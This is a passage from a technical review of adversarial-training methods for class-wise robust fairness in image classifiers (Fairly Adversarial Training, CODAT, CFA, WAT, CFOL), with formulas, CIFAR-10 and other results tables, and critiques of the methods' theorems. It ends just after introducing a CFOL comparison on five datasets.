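The proof also has a gap. Its conclusion that the difference between the class errors grows with ε_train relies on the error of class +1 falling and that of class −1 rising. This conclusion follows only if class −1 already has the higher error, which is true when the training and test margins are equal but may not be when the test margin is much larger.

Two equally common classes in one dimension give a counterexample. Class +1 has centre 2 and standard deviation 1, class −1 has centre −2 and standard deviation 2, and the test margin is 1.5. Training without an attack gives errors under attack of 43.6% for class +1 and 33.7% for class −1. Training at a margin of 0.5 gives 33.8% and 38.6%, which halves the gap. The gap widens again at larger training margins and reaches about 42 points at 1.5. The theorem therefore also needs the condition that the class with the larger standard deviation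 is already the weaker one. In the ResNet50 experiment, cats and deer were already well behind at the smallest training margin, so the trend there does not conflict with the corrected theorem.

### The variance penalty

Fairly Adversarial Training minimises

$$\min_f\; \mathcal{R}_{\text{adv}}(f) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\big(\mathcal{R}_{\text{adv}}(f,i) - \bar{\mathcal{R}}_{\text{adv}}(f)\big)^2$$

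The first term is the average loss on adversarial examples, as in ordinary adversarial training. The second is the variance of the classes' average losses, and λ sets its weight. The penalty uses losses rather than accuracies because accuracy changes in jumps, so it gives no gradient to follow.

In effect, the penalty is a form of reweighting. With classes of equal size, differentiating the objective gives class i the weight

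$$w_i = 1 + 2\lambda\big(\mathcal{R}_{\text{adv}}(f,i) - \bar{\mathcal{R}}_{\text{adv}}(f)\big)$$

At λ = 0.1, the value Ma and colleagues recommend, a class whose loss is 0.5 above the average gets 10% more weight than usual, and one whose loss is 0.5 below gets 10% less. Unlike FRL's multipliers, these weights depend only on the current losses and return to 1 as the losses become equal.

A variance penalty can also make strong classes worse, because training raises a class's loss if its weight becomes negative. At λ = 0.1, this requires a loss 5 below the average, which is very unlikely, since assigning equal probability to ten classes gives a loss of only about 2.3. A larger λ reduces the gap required. In Ma and colleagues' tests, raising λ kept lowering the variance, but average robust accuracy first rose and then fell.

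They also try to justify the penalty theoretically, with an upper bound on the error on unseen images that tightens as the variance between classes falls. The proof is wrong because it requires the average of a squared quantity to be no larger than the square of its average. It cites Jensen's inequality for this step, but that inequality states the reverse. The variance between classes cannot replace the variance between images, because it leaves out differences within each class. The case for the method therefore rests on its experimental results.

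### A small effect on CIFAR-10

The table compares PGD adversarial training with Fairly Adversarial Training on a ResNet18, under C&W at 16/255.

| Training margin | Average, PGD training → with penalty (%) | Variance, PGD training → with penalty (10⁻²) |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 3.61 → 3.23 | 0.11 → 0.08 |
| 8/255 | 12.14 → 12.32 | 0.61 → 0.52 |
| 12/255 | 19.39 → 19.88 | 1.09 → 0.90 |
| 16/255 | 22.03 → 22.21 | 1.38 → 1.22 |

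At a training margin of 16/255, the penalty lowered the variance between classes by 12%, which reduced the standard deviation from 11.7 to 11.0 percentage points, and left average accuracy almost unchanged. The variance still rose steeply with the training margin, from 0.08 to 1.22, so the penalty removed little of the trend that motivated it. With TRADES as the starting point, the corresponding reduction in variance was smaller, from 1.55 to 1.47.

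Ma and colleagues report neither worst-class accuracy nor AutoAttack results in their main tables, and none of their tests use the standard margin of 8/255. A lower variance could come from gains for cats, losses for automobiles, or changes among the classes in between. The average stayed roughly constant, which suggests that some classes gained but doesn't show whether the weakest did.

*Hard Adversarial Example Mining for Improving Robust Fairness* (Lin, Ji and colleagues, 2023) reports worst-class figures for PreAct-ResNet18 networks tested with 20-step PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, SVHN and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The table shows the paper's errors converted to accuracies.

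| Dataset | Average, PGD training → with penalty (%) | Worst class, PGD training → with penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 43.4 → 43.6 | 14.5 → 16.1 |
| SVHN | 50.9 → 41.7 | 34.1 → 24.4 |
| Imagenette | 35.5 → 36.6 | 20.8 → 20.0 |

On CIFAR-10 the worst class gained 1.6 points without lowering the average, though FRL brought the worst class to 27.2% in the same test. The losses on SVHN, more than 9 points in both columns, are harder to interpret. Lin and colleagues write that they used each method's original settings, but Ma and colleagues had experimented only on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so the settings could have been unsuited to SVHN.

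### A stronger version of the penalty

The small gains do not show that penalising variance is a bad idea. Zhi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, arrived at nearly the same objective from distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the loss under the worst permitted mixture of classes. Their method, Class Optimal Distribution Adversarial Training (CODAT), minimises

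$$\bar{\mathcal{R}}_{\text{adv}}(f) + \sqrt{\eta\,\mathrm{Var}_i\big(\mathcal{R}_{\text{adv}}(f,i)\big)}$$

where η limits how far the mixture may depart from equal shares. Because of the square root, the extra weight depends on how many standard deviations a class lies from the average. With η = 0.3, their setting for ResNet-18, a class one standard deviation above the average counts 55% more than usual, however small the standard deviation is. The pressure on the weakest classes does not fade as the gap narrows, as it does in Fairly Adversarial Training.

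Zhi and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 with AutoAttack at 8/255 on four datasets. The fourth, STL-10, is another set of photographs in ten classes.

| Dataset | Average, PGD training → CODAT (%) | Worst class, PGD training → CODAT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.0 → 46.6 | 18.8 → 32.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.2 → 22.9 | 1.0 → 2.0 |
| SVHN | 47.3 → 46.3 | 31.9 → 38.6 |
| STL-10 | 33.9 → 29.5 | 5.8 → 13.3 |

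On CIFAR-10, CODAT raised worst-class accuracy by 13.5 points and lowered average accuracy by 0.4 points. TRADES had a higher average in the same test, 49.5%, but a worst-class accuracy of only 24.5%. CODAT also lowered clean accuracy from 83.8% to 80.6%. Its worst-class gain on CIFAR-100 amounts to a single image, since the dataset has only 100 test images per class.

Zhi and colleagues did not test Fairly Adversarial Training, so the comparison between the two penalties is indirect. The heavier weights probably account for much of the difference, but as η grew, average robust accuracy fell steadily, while worst-class accuracy rose at first and then fell too. For the larger WRN-34-10, Zhi and colleagues chose η = 0.8, which gives a negative weight to any class whose loss is more than about 1.1 standard deviations below the average. The training objective could therefore reward making the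 easiest classes less robust.

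## Class-wise calibrated margins: weaker attacks on hard classes

Class-wise Calibrated Fair Adversarial Training (CFA), by Wei and colleagues, sets each class's perturbation margin according to how well the network already does on that class, so a class with low robust accuracy in training gets a small margin and a weaker attack. FRL instead strengthens the attack on hard classes, while Fairly Adversarial Training and CODAT change how much each class counts but train every class against the same attack. Wei and colleagues present CFA as a way to improve both the worst class and the average.

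### A feature that is less reliable for the hard class

Wei and colleagues motivate the smaller margins with a two-class model. In its simplest version, each example has two features. The first is +1 or −1, and the attacker's changes are too small to flip its sign. It matches the true label with probability p, which is higher for the easy class than for the hard one. The second feature is only weakly informative and follows a Gaussian with variance 1, centred at η for class +1 and at −η for class −1.

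The classifier multiplies the first feature by a weight w, adds the second, and answers with the sign of the total. A larger w therefore means more reliance on the feature that survives an attack. The attacker shifts the second feature by 2η, so that on average it points to the wrong class. For a class with reliability p, the clean accuracy A and the robust accuracy R are

$$A(w) = p\,\Phi(w+\eta) + (1-p)\,\Phi(\eta - w)$$

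$$R(w) = p\,\Phi(w-\eta) + (1-p)\,\Phi(-\eta-w)$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. In each formula, the first term covers examples whose first feature is right. The second covers those where it is wrong but the second feature outweighs it. With η = 0.4 and reliabilities of 0.85 and 0.70, the formulas give these accuracies:

| Weight w | Clean, easy class (%) | Clean, hard class (%) | Robust, easy class (%) | Robust, hard class (%) |
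|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.2 | 72.6 | 62.9 | 53.2 |
| 2 | 85.1 | 71.1 | 80.5 | 66.4 |
| 3 | 85.0 | 70.1 | 84.6 | 69.7 |

Both classes become more robust as w grows, but the easy class gains more (21.7 points against 16.5), and the gap between them widens from 9.7 to 14.9 points. The hard class also loses clean accuracy, while the easy class gains some. Clean accuracy is highest at

$$w = \frac{1}{2\eta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

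which is about 2.2 for the easy class and 1.1 for the hard one.

Stronger training attacks increase w. If both classes are equally common and the attacker can shift the second feature by ε during training, the same formula gives the best shared weight. The average reliability (0.775) replaces p, and η − ε replaces η. The best shared weight is 1.5 without an attack and 3.1 when ε = 0.2. A weight of 3.1 is well past the point where the hard class's clean accuracy starts to fall.

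This is a weaker argument for small margins than it may seem, because the hard class's robust accuracy never falls as w grows. Larger margins harm only clean accuracy, and the harm is small. Between w = 1 and w = 3, the hard class loses 2.5 points of clean accuracy and gains 16.5 points of robust accuracy.

### Uniform margins in real networks

On CIFAR-10, hard classes did worse than the model predicts. In Wei and colleagues' uniform-margin experiment, margins above 8/255 also lowered these classes' robust accuracy at the best stage of training. In Ma and colleagues' FGSM tests, robust accuracy fell for cats.

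A likely reason is that a real network can lose much more clean accuracy on a hard class than the two-class model allows. In the model, the hard class's clean accuracy cannot fall below 70% as w grows, because the first feature is right that often. Photographs of cats have no feature that guarantees such a minimum. Since robust error includes clean error, a large enough loss of clean accuracy also lowers robust accuracy.

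Wei and colleagues make a similar argument about β in TRADES. A large β for the worst class lowered average clean accuracy without making that class more robust. Lee and colleagues saw the same effect in their experiments and decided not to vary β by class.

Tian and colleagues' experiment suggests a limit to this argument. Lowering β for dogs, one of the harder classes, helped cats but made dogs less robust. However, they cut β twelvefold, far more than CFA ever does.

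### Swings in worst-class accuracy

Wei and colleagues also found that worst-class accuracy can change sharply within a few epochs while the average hardly moves. At epoch 108 of one training run, average robust accuracy was 53.2% and worst-class accuracy 23.5%. Two epochs later they were 52.6% and 28.1%. (The averages are too high for AutoAttack, so these figures come from a weaker attack.)

Each class has 1,000 test images. In two epochs, the class that was weakest at epoch 108 gained at least 46 correct classifications under attack, while the other nine classes together lost at least 106. Both checkpoints were tested on the same images, so these changes came from the network rather than the sample.

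Lee and colleagues trained networks with TRADES three times and tested the last five checkpoints of each run. Average robust accuracy varied by about ±0.2 points and worst-class accuracy by about ±1.2, which suggests how large such variation usually is.

The choice of checkpoint therefore matters. Choosing between the two epochs by average accuracy would keep epoch 108 and lose 4.6 points on the worst class. Choosing by worst-class accuracy on the test set favors checkpoints that scored well by chance. If two methods are compared on one checkpoint each, their worst-class accuracy could differ by several points because of checkpoint choice alone.

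### The three parts of CFA

CFA sets the margin and β separately for each class and updates them as training proceeds. For class k the rules of Wei and colleagues are

$$\varepsilon_k \leftarrow (\lambda_1 + t_k)\,\varepsilon \qquad\qquad \beta_k \leftarrow (\lambda_2 + t_k)\,\beta$$

Here ε and β are the usual values, and t_k is the class's robust training accuracy, the share of its training images that the network classifies correctly under the training attack. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set a floor. (The paper's pseudocode misprints β as ε in the second rule.) The second rule applies only to methods with a β, such as TRADES, so with PGD adversarial training, CFA changes only the margins and the weight averaging.

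The code released with *Class-wise Calibrated Fair Adversarial Training* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) includes an example command that sets λ₁ to 0.5 for PGD adversarial training. With the usual margin of 8/255, this keeps each class's margin between 4/255 and 12/255. A class gets the usual margin when its robust training accuracy is 50%.

A larger β would also make a class's total loss larger, and so give that class more influence on training. CFA prevents this by dividing the TRADES loss by 1 + β_k:

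$$\frac{1}{1+\beta_k}\,L\big(f(x),y\big) + \frac{\beta_k}{1+\beta_k}\,\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon_k}\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big)$$

The two coefficients now add up to 1 for every class. For example, a hard class might have a robust training accuracy of 30% and an easy one 70%, with λ₁ and λ₂ both set to 0.5 and β to its usual value of 6.

| Quantity | Hard class | Easy class |
|---|---|---|
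| Robust training accuracy t_k | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Margin | 6.4/255 | 9.6/255 |
| β_k | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| Coefficient of the clean loss | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Coefficient of the penalty | 0.83 | 0.88 |

The hard class gets a weaker attack and a milder penalty, and its clean loss counts about 40% more than the easy class's. So CFA reweights the classes somewhat under TRADES, even though it has no explicit class weights.

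The updates are self-correcting because t_k is measured under the attack that the margin controls. When an easy class gets a larger margin, its training images become harder, its robust training accuracy falls, and the next update reduces the margin. The reverse happens for a hard class. If each extra 1/255 of margin lowered a class's robust training accuracy by 5 points, the two classes in the example would settle at margins of about 6.9/255 and 9.1/255, closer together than after the first update.

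Robust training accuracy also tends to rise for all classes as the network memorizes its training images. If cats reached 60% and automobiles 95% late in training, their margins would be 8.8/255 and 11.6/255. The "weaker" attack on a hard class is therefore weaker only than the attacks on easier classes, and late in training it can be stronger than the standard attack.

The third part of CFA deals with the swings between epochs. Ordinary weight averaging (EMA) updates a running average of the parameters,

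$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \alpha\,\bar\theta + (1-\alpha)\,\theta$$

where α is a constant slightly below 1. CFA does the same but skips any checkpoint whose worst-class robust accuracy on held-out images is below a threshold, which the released code sets to 20%. For this check Wei and colleagues hold out 2% of the training set. On CIFAR-10 that is about 100 images per class, so chance alone can move a measured class accuracy by around 4 points. The filter will sometimes reject a checkpoint that is good enough and accept one that is not.

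### How much of the gain comes from averaging

CFA includes weight averaging, which improves results by itself, so comparing CFA with plain adversarial training would overstate the gains from its class-specific parts. Wei and colleagues therefore also tested each baseline with ordinary weight averaging. These are their AutoAttack results for PGD adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with a PreAct-ResNet18.

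| Training | Average robust accuracy (%) | Worst-class robust accuracy (%) | Class gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46.7 | 20.1 | 26.6 |
| PGD with EMA | 49.6 | 21.3 | 28.3 |
| PGD with CFA | 50.1 | 24.4 | 25.7 |

Ordinary averaging alone accounts for 2.9 of the 3.4 points that CFA adds to average robustness, but only 1.2 of the 4.3 points it adds for the worst class. The other 3.1 points for that class come from the class-specific margins and the filter. Ordinary averaging therefore widened the gap between the average and the worst class, while full CFA made it only 0.9 points narrower than under plain PGD training.

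Lee and colleagues re-ran CFA with TRADES in its original training set-up, adding CFA's parts step by step. They tested with Adaptive Auto Attack, which is more efficient than AutoAttack and intended for the same kind of rigorous test.

| Training | Clean, average (%) | Clean, worst class (%) | Robust, average (%) | Robust, worst class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 84.1 | 67.2 | 48.9 | 20.4 |
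| With EMA | 84.0 | 66.9 | 50.6 | 22.2 |
| With class-specific margins and β | 81.7 | 65.8 | 49.8 | 22.6 |
| With class-specific margins and β, and EMA | 81.7 | 66.2 | 51.0 | 23.2 |
| Full CFA (EMA with the filter) | 79.8 | 65.2 | 50.8 | 27.6 |

Full CFA raised worst-class accuracy by 7.2 points and average accuracy by 1.9 points over plain TRADES. But compared with TRADES with weight averaging, the class-specific margins and β added only 1.0 point to worst-class accuracy and 0.4 to average accuracy. The filter then raised worst-class accuracy by another 4.5 points and lowered average accuracy by 0.2.

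The filter may work mainly as early stopping. Lee and colleagues tested the CFA networks after the second drop in the learning rate, late in a 200-epoch schedule, when robust overfitting has usually set in. If late checkpoints keep failing to meet the threshold, the running average stops changing and preserves a network from earlier in training.

Two details in the results fit this explanation. The worst-class accuracy of full CFA varied by only ±0.04 points between checkpoints, less than the 0.1-point effect of a single test image. When Lee and colleagues combined the filter with their method, DAFA, it raised worst-class accuracy by only 0.5 points over ordinary averaging. DAFA's networks already had worst-class accuracy near 30%, so few of their checkpoints would have fallen below a threshold of 20%.

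The main drawback of CFA is lower clean accuracy, which fell by 4.3 points on average and 2.0 points for the worst class. The class-specific margins and β accounted for 2.3 points of the average drop and the filter for 1.9, so weight averaging caused almost none of it. The trade-off was worse with a shorter schedule of 110 epochs, where CFA raised worst-class robust accuracy from 21.3% to 27.0% but lowered average robust accuracy from 49.8% to 48.3% and clean accuracy from 82.0% to 76.8%. Whether CFA improves both worst-class and average robust accuracy therefore depends on the training schedule.

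Lee and colleagues also ran the method on CIFAR-100 and STL-10. All figures are robust accuracies.

| Training | CIFAR-100, average (%) | CIFAR-100, worst class (%) | STL-10, average (%) | STL-10, worst class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 24.7 | 1.1 | 28.4 | 5.5 |
| With EMA | 26.8 | 1.7 | 31.8 | 7.0 |
| With class-specific margins and β, and EMA | 26.5 | 1.5 | 31.8 | 7.6 |
| Full CFA | 23.5 | 1.7 | 31.9 | 7.7 |

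CFA did little for the worst class on either dataset beyond what averaging had done. On CIFAR-100 it also lowered the average by 3.3 points compared with TRADES and EMA. A threshold of 20% makes no sense when the worst class has a robust accuracy of 1% or 2%, so the filter needs new settings for each dataset. Lee and colleagues tried several settings, including the original ones, and reported those with the highest worst-class accuracy.

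### Larger or smaller margins for hard classes

CFA and FRL give opposite advice about margins, each supported by a theoretical model. Their conclusions differ partly because each model leaves out the parameter that can change in the other. In the Gaussian model of Xu and colleagues, the classifier's weights are fixed in proportion and only the intercept can change, while the formulas above have no intercept and only the weight w can change. If one class gets a larger margin in those formulas, the classifier can respond only by relying more on the robust feature for both classes, because it cannot move the boundary to give one class more room.

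In a model with an intercept, a larger margin does that. Lee and colleagues prove it for two Gaussian classes of equal variance, where the best boundary lies midway between the two centres after the attack has moved them. Suppose the centres are at 1 and −1, the standard deviations are 1, and the training margins are 0.6 for the first class and 0.2 for the second. The attack moves the centres to 0.4 and −0.8, which moves the boundary from 0 to −0.2. When both classes then face a test margin of 0.4, the robust error is 21.2% for the first class and 34.5% for the second. Equal training margins would have given 27.4% for both, so the unequal margins lower the first class's error by 6.2 points and raise the second's by 7.1.

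Lee and colleagues saw the same effect in networks trained to separate birds from cats. Whichever class had the larger training margin did better on both clean and attacked images, with TRADES and with PGD adversarial training.

The two kinds of training gave different results on the full ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset. Lee and colleagues tested DAFA's margins without its loss weights. These margins are larger for hard classes than for similar but easier classes.

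| Training | Network | Average robust accuracy, equal → adjusted margins (%) | Worst-class robust accuracy, equal → adjusted margins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | ResNet-18 | 49.8 → 49.5 | 21.3 → 23.6 |
| TRADES | WRN28 | 54.0 → 53.5 | 26.2 → 28.8 |
| PGD | ResNet-18 | 48.7 → 48.9 | 18.3 → 15.2 |

Larger margins for hard classes helped the worst class under TRADES and hurt it under PGD training. Lee and colleagues point out that TRADES also trains on clean images, while PGD training uses only attacked ones. They suggest that with two classes, a network can still classify the area around each class's clean images correctly without training on them, but with ten classes, it can assign that area to a third class. Consistent with this explanation, the larger margins lowered worst-class clean accuracy from 64.6% to 54.9% under PGD training but left it about the same under TRADES.

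They tested the explanation with a variant of PGD training that uses random points between each clean image and its attacked version, so the network also learns the area around the clean images. In this variant, larger margins for hard classes raised worst-class robust accuracy by about 2 points, to 16.4%.

These results explain part of the disagreement. FRL trains on clean images and uses the TRADES penalty, and larger margins tend to help in that setting. CFA's 3.1-point gain over averaging came with PGD training, where smaller margins for hard classes probably work better, although the filter may have contributed much of that gain.

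CFA also has a small advantage with TRADES. In Lee and colleagues' re-run, its class-specific margins and β raised worst-class accuracy from 20.4% to 22.6% without any averaging. DAFA's margins, which strengthen attacks on hard classes instead of weakening them, raised it by about as much. CFA's gain may not come from its margins, though, because its rule for β also gives more weight to the clean loss of hard classes. Lee and colleagues found that this kind of weighting can have a large effect. DAFA's weights on the clean loss, used without its margins, raised worst-class accuracy from 21.3% to 28.1%. The gains of about 2 points from CFA and from DAFA's margins are also not much larger than the usual variation between checkpoints.

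Wei and colleagues instead attribute FRL's success with larger margins to a reduction in robust overfitting, since larger perturbations make the training images harder to memorise. This would help most during FRL's long fine-tuning of an already trained network. On this view, the larger margins do not correct any bias against hard classes.

That explanation fits the TRADES results of Lee and colleagues less well. Their networks trained for 110 epochs, and the learning rate dropped at epochs 100 and 105, which left little time for late overfitting. Larger margins for hard classes still raised worst-class accuracy by 2 to 3 points on both networks. CFA may benefit from the effect too, since its margins grow as robust training accuracy rises.

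## Worst-class training as a game: WAT and class focused online learning

Most of the methods so far try to reduce the differences in robustness between classes. Two methods from 2023 instead aim to make the weakest class as robust as possible: Worst-class Adversarial Training, which Li and Liu proposed in *WAT*, and class focused online learning (CFOL), which Pethick, Chrysos and Cevher proposed in *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class*. Both treat training as a game between a learner that adjusts the network and an adversary that chooses which classes to emphasize.

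### From equal classes to a better worst class

More equal accuracy across classes can leave the weakest class worse off. Li and Liu tested the class weights of Benz and colleagues under the C&W attack and found a standard deviation between classes of 5 percentage points, against 12 for WAT. But WAT had higher accuracy both on the worst class (33.3% against 31.3%) and on average (47.6% against 41.6%).

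The new objective is

$$\min_f\,\max_{k}\;\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(f,k)$$

where the maximum runs over the classes. Making automobiles less robust never improves this objective, whereas it can reduce a variance penalty. On the other hand, the objective gives no credit for improving any class except the worst, so nothing in it protects the average.

### Varying the weight of one class

The obvious way to help the worst class is to give it more weight. Li and Liu tested this on cats, the worst class, by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with TRADES. They varied the weight of cats from 0.05 to 0.25 and divided the rest equally among the other nine classes, so a weight of 0.10 treats all classes equally. As the weight increases from 0.05 to 0.15, worst-class robust accuracy "grows by 23.1%" and average robust accuracy drops by 0.09%. Increasing the weight further, from 0.15 to 0.25, lowers both.

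The paper doesn't say whether these percentages are relative, but the first almost certainly is. Ordinary TRADES had a worst-class accuracy of 25.6% under 20-step PGD. A rise of 23.1 percentage points centered on that value would go from about 14% to 37%. Adjusting one weight by hand would then have matched WAT, which reached 36.6% under a longer PGD attack. A relative rise of 23.1% is only 5 or 6 points. The change in the average is negligible either way.

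The decline above 0.15 probably means that another class, such as deer, became the weakest as its weight shrank. The best weight for one class therefore depends on the weights of the others, and it can change during training. Li and Liu conclude that good weights are hard to find by hand.

### The Hedge update

In the game, the adversary chooses a mixture of classes, the learner trains the network on that mixture, and the adversary then sees each class's loss and adjusts the mixture. Allowing mixtures doesn't change the objective, because the most damaging mixture puts all its weight on the worst class. But it makes training more stable, because a network trained only on cats could reduce its loss by answering "cat" to every picture.

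The adversary sets its weights with Hedge, an algorithm that Freund and Schapire published in 1997. Hedge adds up each choice's past losses and gives more weight to choices with larger totals. In WAT, the weights after t epochs are

$$w_k^{t+1} = \frac{\exp\big(\eta\sum_{i=1}^{t} L_k^{\text{val}}(f^i)\big)}{\sum_{j=0}^{K}\exp\big(\eta\sum_{i=1}^{t} L_j^{\text{val}}(f^i)\big)}$$

Here L_k^val is the TRADES loss of class k on held-out images, fⁱ is the network after epoch i, and η controls how fast the class weights change. For CIFAR-10, Li and Liu hold out 300 images per class.

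The sum in the denominator starts at 0 because the adversary can choose any of the K classes or, as choice 0, the average over all of them. The average loss cannot exceed the worst class's loss, so the extra choice leaves the objective unchanged. It does affect training, because the weight on choice 0 is shared equally among the classes.

Suppose there are three classes and η is 0.5. All four choices start with a weight of 0.25. Each cell below gives the loss in that round, followed by the weight for the next round.

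| Round | Cat | Bird | Truck | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 → 0.33 | 1.4 → 0.24 | 0.8 → 0.18 | 1.4 → 0.24 |
| 2 | 1.6 → 0.37 | 1.4 → 0.25 | 0.9 → 0.14 | 1.3 → 0.24 |
| 3 | 1.3 → 0.37 | 1.5 → 0.27 | 1.1 → 0.13 | 1.3 → 0.23 |

After the first round, the exponential is exp(0.5 × 2.0) = 2.72 for cat, 2.01 for both bird and the average, and 1.49 for truck. The four values add up to 8.24, so cat's weight is 2.72/8.24 = 0.33. Adding a third of the average's weight brings cat's total share of the training loss to 0.41.

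In the third round, bird has the highest loss, but cat keeps the largest weight because its accumulated loss is still higher (4.9 against 4.3). If bird's loss stayed 0.2 above cat's, its weight would catch up after three more rounds. Using accumulated loss makes the weights less sensitive to swings between epochs, but slower to respond when the worst class really changes.

The average gives the easy classes limited protection. If cat's loss stayed 0.5 above the average for 100 epochs, cat's weight would be about 150 times the average's, even at η = 0.1. The easy classes would then have almost no influence on training until their own losses rose.

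### WAT's results

Li and Liu tested several values of η on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. Robust accuracies are under AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean, average (%) | Robust, average (%) | Robust, worst class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 82.1 | 48.6 | 21.7 |
| WAT, η = 0.01 | 81.5 | 47.7 | 22.6 |
| WAT, η = 0.05 | 81.8 | 47.1 | 28.1 |
| WAT, η = 0.1 | 81.0 | 46.0 | 30.1 |
| WAT, η = 0.5 | 79.3 | 44.0 | 31.1 |

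At η = 0.1, the value Li and Liu use for their main results, WAT raised worst-class accuracy by 8.4 points and lowered average accuracy by 2.6. Raising η to 0.5 lowered the average by another 2.1 points and raised worst-class accuracy by another 1.0, about as much as worst-class accuracy usually varies between checkpoints. Li and Liu also combine the changes in worst-class and average accuracy into a single score.

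On a WRN-34-10, worst-class accuracy rose from 20.9% to 30.7%, while average accuracy fell from 51.2% to 49.1%. On CIFAR-100, worst-class accuracy rose from 1% to 3%, or two more correctly classified test images.

Later measurements support the CIFAR-10 result. Zhang and colleagues measured 30.7% for WAT's worst class on a similar network, and Zhi and colleagues measured 30.9%. WAT adds little training time. Zhang and colleagues timed an epoch at 2.88 minutes with WAT and 2.63 with TRADES.

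### What WAT's theorem bounds

Li and Liu support the method with a theorem about the worst-class loss over T epochs:

$$\max_k\,\min_t\, L_k^{\text{val}}(f^t) \;\le\; A + \frac{\log(K+1)}{T\eta}$$

Here A is the held-out loss under the adversary's weights, averaged over all the epochs. They interpret the left side as the worst-class loss of the best classifier. But the minimum over epochs is inside the maximum over classes, so it can fall at a different epoch for each class. Suppose training lasts two epochs and there are two classes. The first network has losses of 0.2 and 0.8, and the second has 0.8 and 0.2. Each class has a loss of 0.2 at its best epoch, so the left side is 0.2, yet both networks have a worst-class loss of 0.8. A bound on a single network's worst-class loss would need the minimum outside the maximum, which gives the smallest worst-class loss over epochs.

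The paper's formula for choosing the final network has the same order. Li and Liu presumably meant to select the epoch with the lowest worst-class validation loss.

Their proof contains a more useful result. Before the last step, it bounds every class's average loss over all the epochs:

$$(1-\eta)\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} L_k^{\text{val}}(f^t) \;\le\; A + \frac{\log(K+1)}{T\eta}$$

This bound applies to a classifier that picks one of the T networks at random for each image. In the two-epoch example, its expected loss is 0.5 on both classes. *Minimax Group Fairness* (2020), which applies the same game to groups within a dataset, uses this random mixture as its final model. WAT instead returns a single network. Li and Liu also replace each class's average loss with the loss from its best epoch, which weakens the bound.

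Even the stronger version guarantees little about how well the network learns. A is a loss the network had during training, so it stays high if the network learns nothing. Hedge only guarantees that the adversary chose its weights nearly as well as if it had put all the weight on the hardest class from the start. With ten classes, 100 epochs and η = 0.1, the second term adds 0.24, about a quarter of the 0-to-1 range that the theorem assumes for losses. The TRADES loss has no upper limit, so it does not satisfy this assumption.

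A second theorem bounds the worst-class loss on unseen images. As stated, the bound holds for every network, however it was trained, although Li and Liu write that it applies only to methods that optimise the worst class. It therefore gives no reason to prefer WAT to other methods, and the evidence for WAT comes from its experiments.

### Sampling classes in CFOL

CFOL, by Pethick and colleagues, uses nearly the same game as WAT but updates the class weights differently. WAT measures the loss of every class once per epoch, on held-out images. CFOL updates the weights throughout training, based only on the training images it samples. It therefore uses Exp3, a relative of Hedge for cases where a player sees only the outcome of its own choice.

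CFOL draws a class y from a distribution p and then a random training image of that class. It attacks the image with PGD, trains the network on the result, and checks whether the network misclassified it. If so, it raises the score s of that class:

$$s_y \leftarrow s_y + \frac{\eta}{p_y}$$

The paper prints a minus sign, which would favour the easy classes and contradicts the paper's description of the method. Dividing by p_y corrects for how often CFOL draws the class. Suppose the network misclassifies 70% of attacked cat images. If CFOL draws cats 20% of the time, each error on a cat adds 5η. These errors occur in 14% of draws, so the average increase is 0.7η per draw. If CFOL drew cats 10% of the time, each error would add 10η and the average would be the same.

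The new distribution is

$$p_y = \frac{\gamma}{K} + (1-\gamma)\,\frac{\exp(s_y)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j)}$$

The first part guarantees every class a minimum share of the draws. Without it, a class with a tiny p_y would have a huge jump in its score whenever the network misclassified one of its examples. With ten classes and the usual setting of γ = 0.5, each class makes up between 5% and 55% of the draws. Unlike the average in WAT, this minimum cannot shrink during training.

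CFOL changes which images the network trains on but leaves their losses unweighted. When Pethick and colleagues instead drew images uniformly and weighted their gradients, the results were similar, with a worst-class accuracy of 31.0% compared with 32.0% for CFOL.

### CFOL's guarantee

CFOL adapts focused online learning, a method from *Minimizing the Maximal Loss* (Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler, 2016) in which an adversary chooses individual training examples. In CFOL, the adversary chooses classes instead. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training examples but only ten classes, so CFOL's adversary has far less to learn.

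Pethick and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\max_y \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\hat L_y(\theta^{t_j}) \le \frac{6C}{T} + \sqrt{\frac{4K\ell}{T}} + \frac{(1+2K)\ell}{3T} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ell}{n}} + \frac{2\ell}{3n}, \qquad \ell = \log\frac{2K}{\delta}$$

The left side is the error on the worst class of training images, after averaging each class's error over n networks taken from random points in training. T is the number of training steps. C is the mistake bound, an upper limit on the network's total errors during training, whichever classes the adversary chooses.

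Here every class is evaluated on the same set of networks, so the theorem avoids the problem in WAT's. But it applies to a large ensemble. With ten classes and 95% confidence, the fourth term falls to 0.1 only when n is about 1,200. Pethick and colleagues note that one network is enough in practice, but this is an experimental finding that doesn't follow from the theorem.

The first term is a bigger problem. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative if C is more than a sixth of T, meaning the network may misclassify more than one in six attacked images over all of training. Robust networks on CIFAR-10 fail on about half the test images.

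The theory also gives a formula for choosing η. Assuming 200 passes through CIFAR-10 and errors on half the images, the formula gives about 10⁻⁴, whereas Pethick and colleagues used 2 × 10⁻⁶. They take the difference as a sign that the mistake bound doesn't hold for every sequence of classes.

Zhi and colleagues criticise WAT and CFOL for using heuristic class weights and for updating them separately from the network. The first criticism is too strong, because Hedge and Exp3 have proven guarantees for the adversary. The second is closer to the real weakness, since neither theorem shows that a deep network will respond well to the class weights.

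### CFOL on five datasets

Pethick and colleagues compared CFOL with PGD adversarial training on ResNet-18 networks, under 20-step PGD at 8/255. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced, 200-class version of ImageNet.

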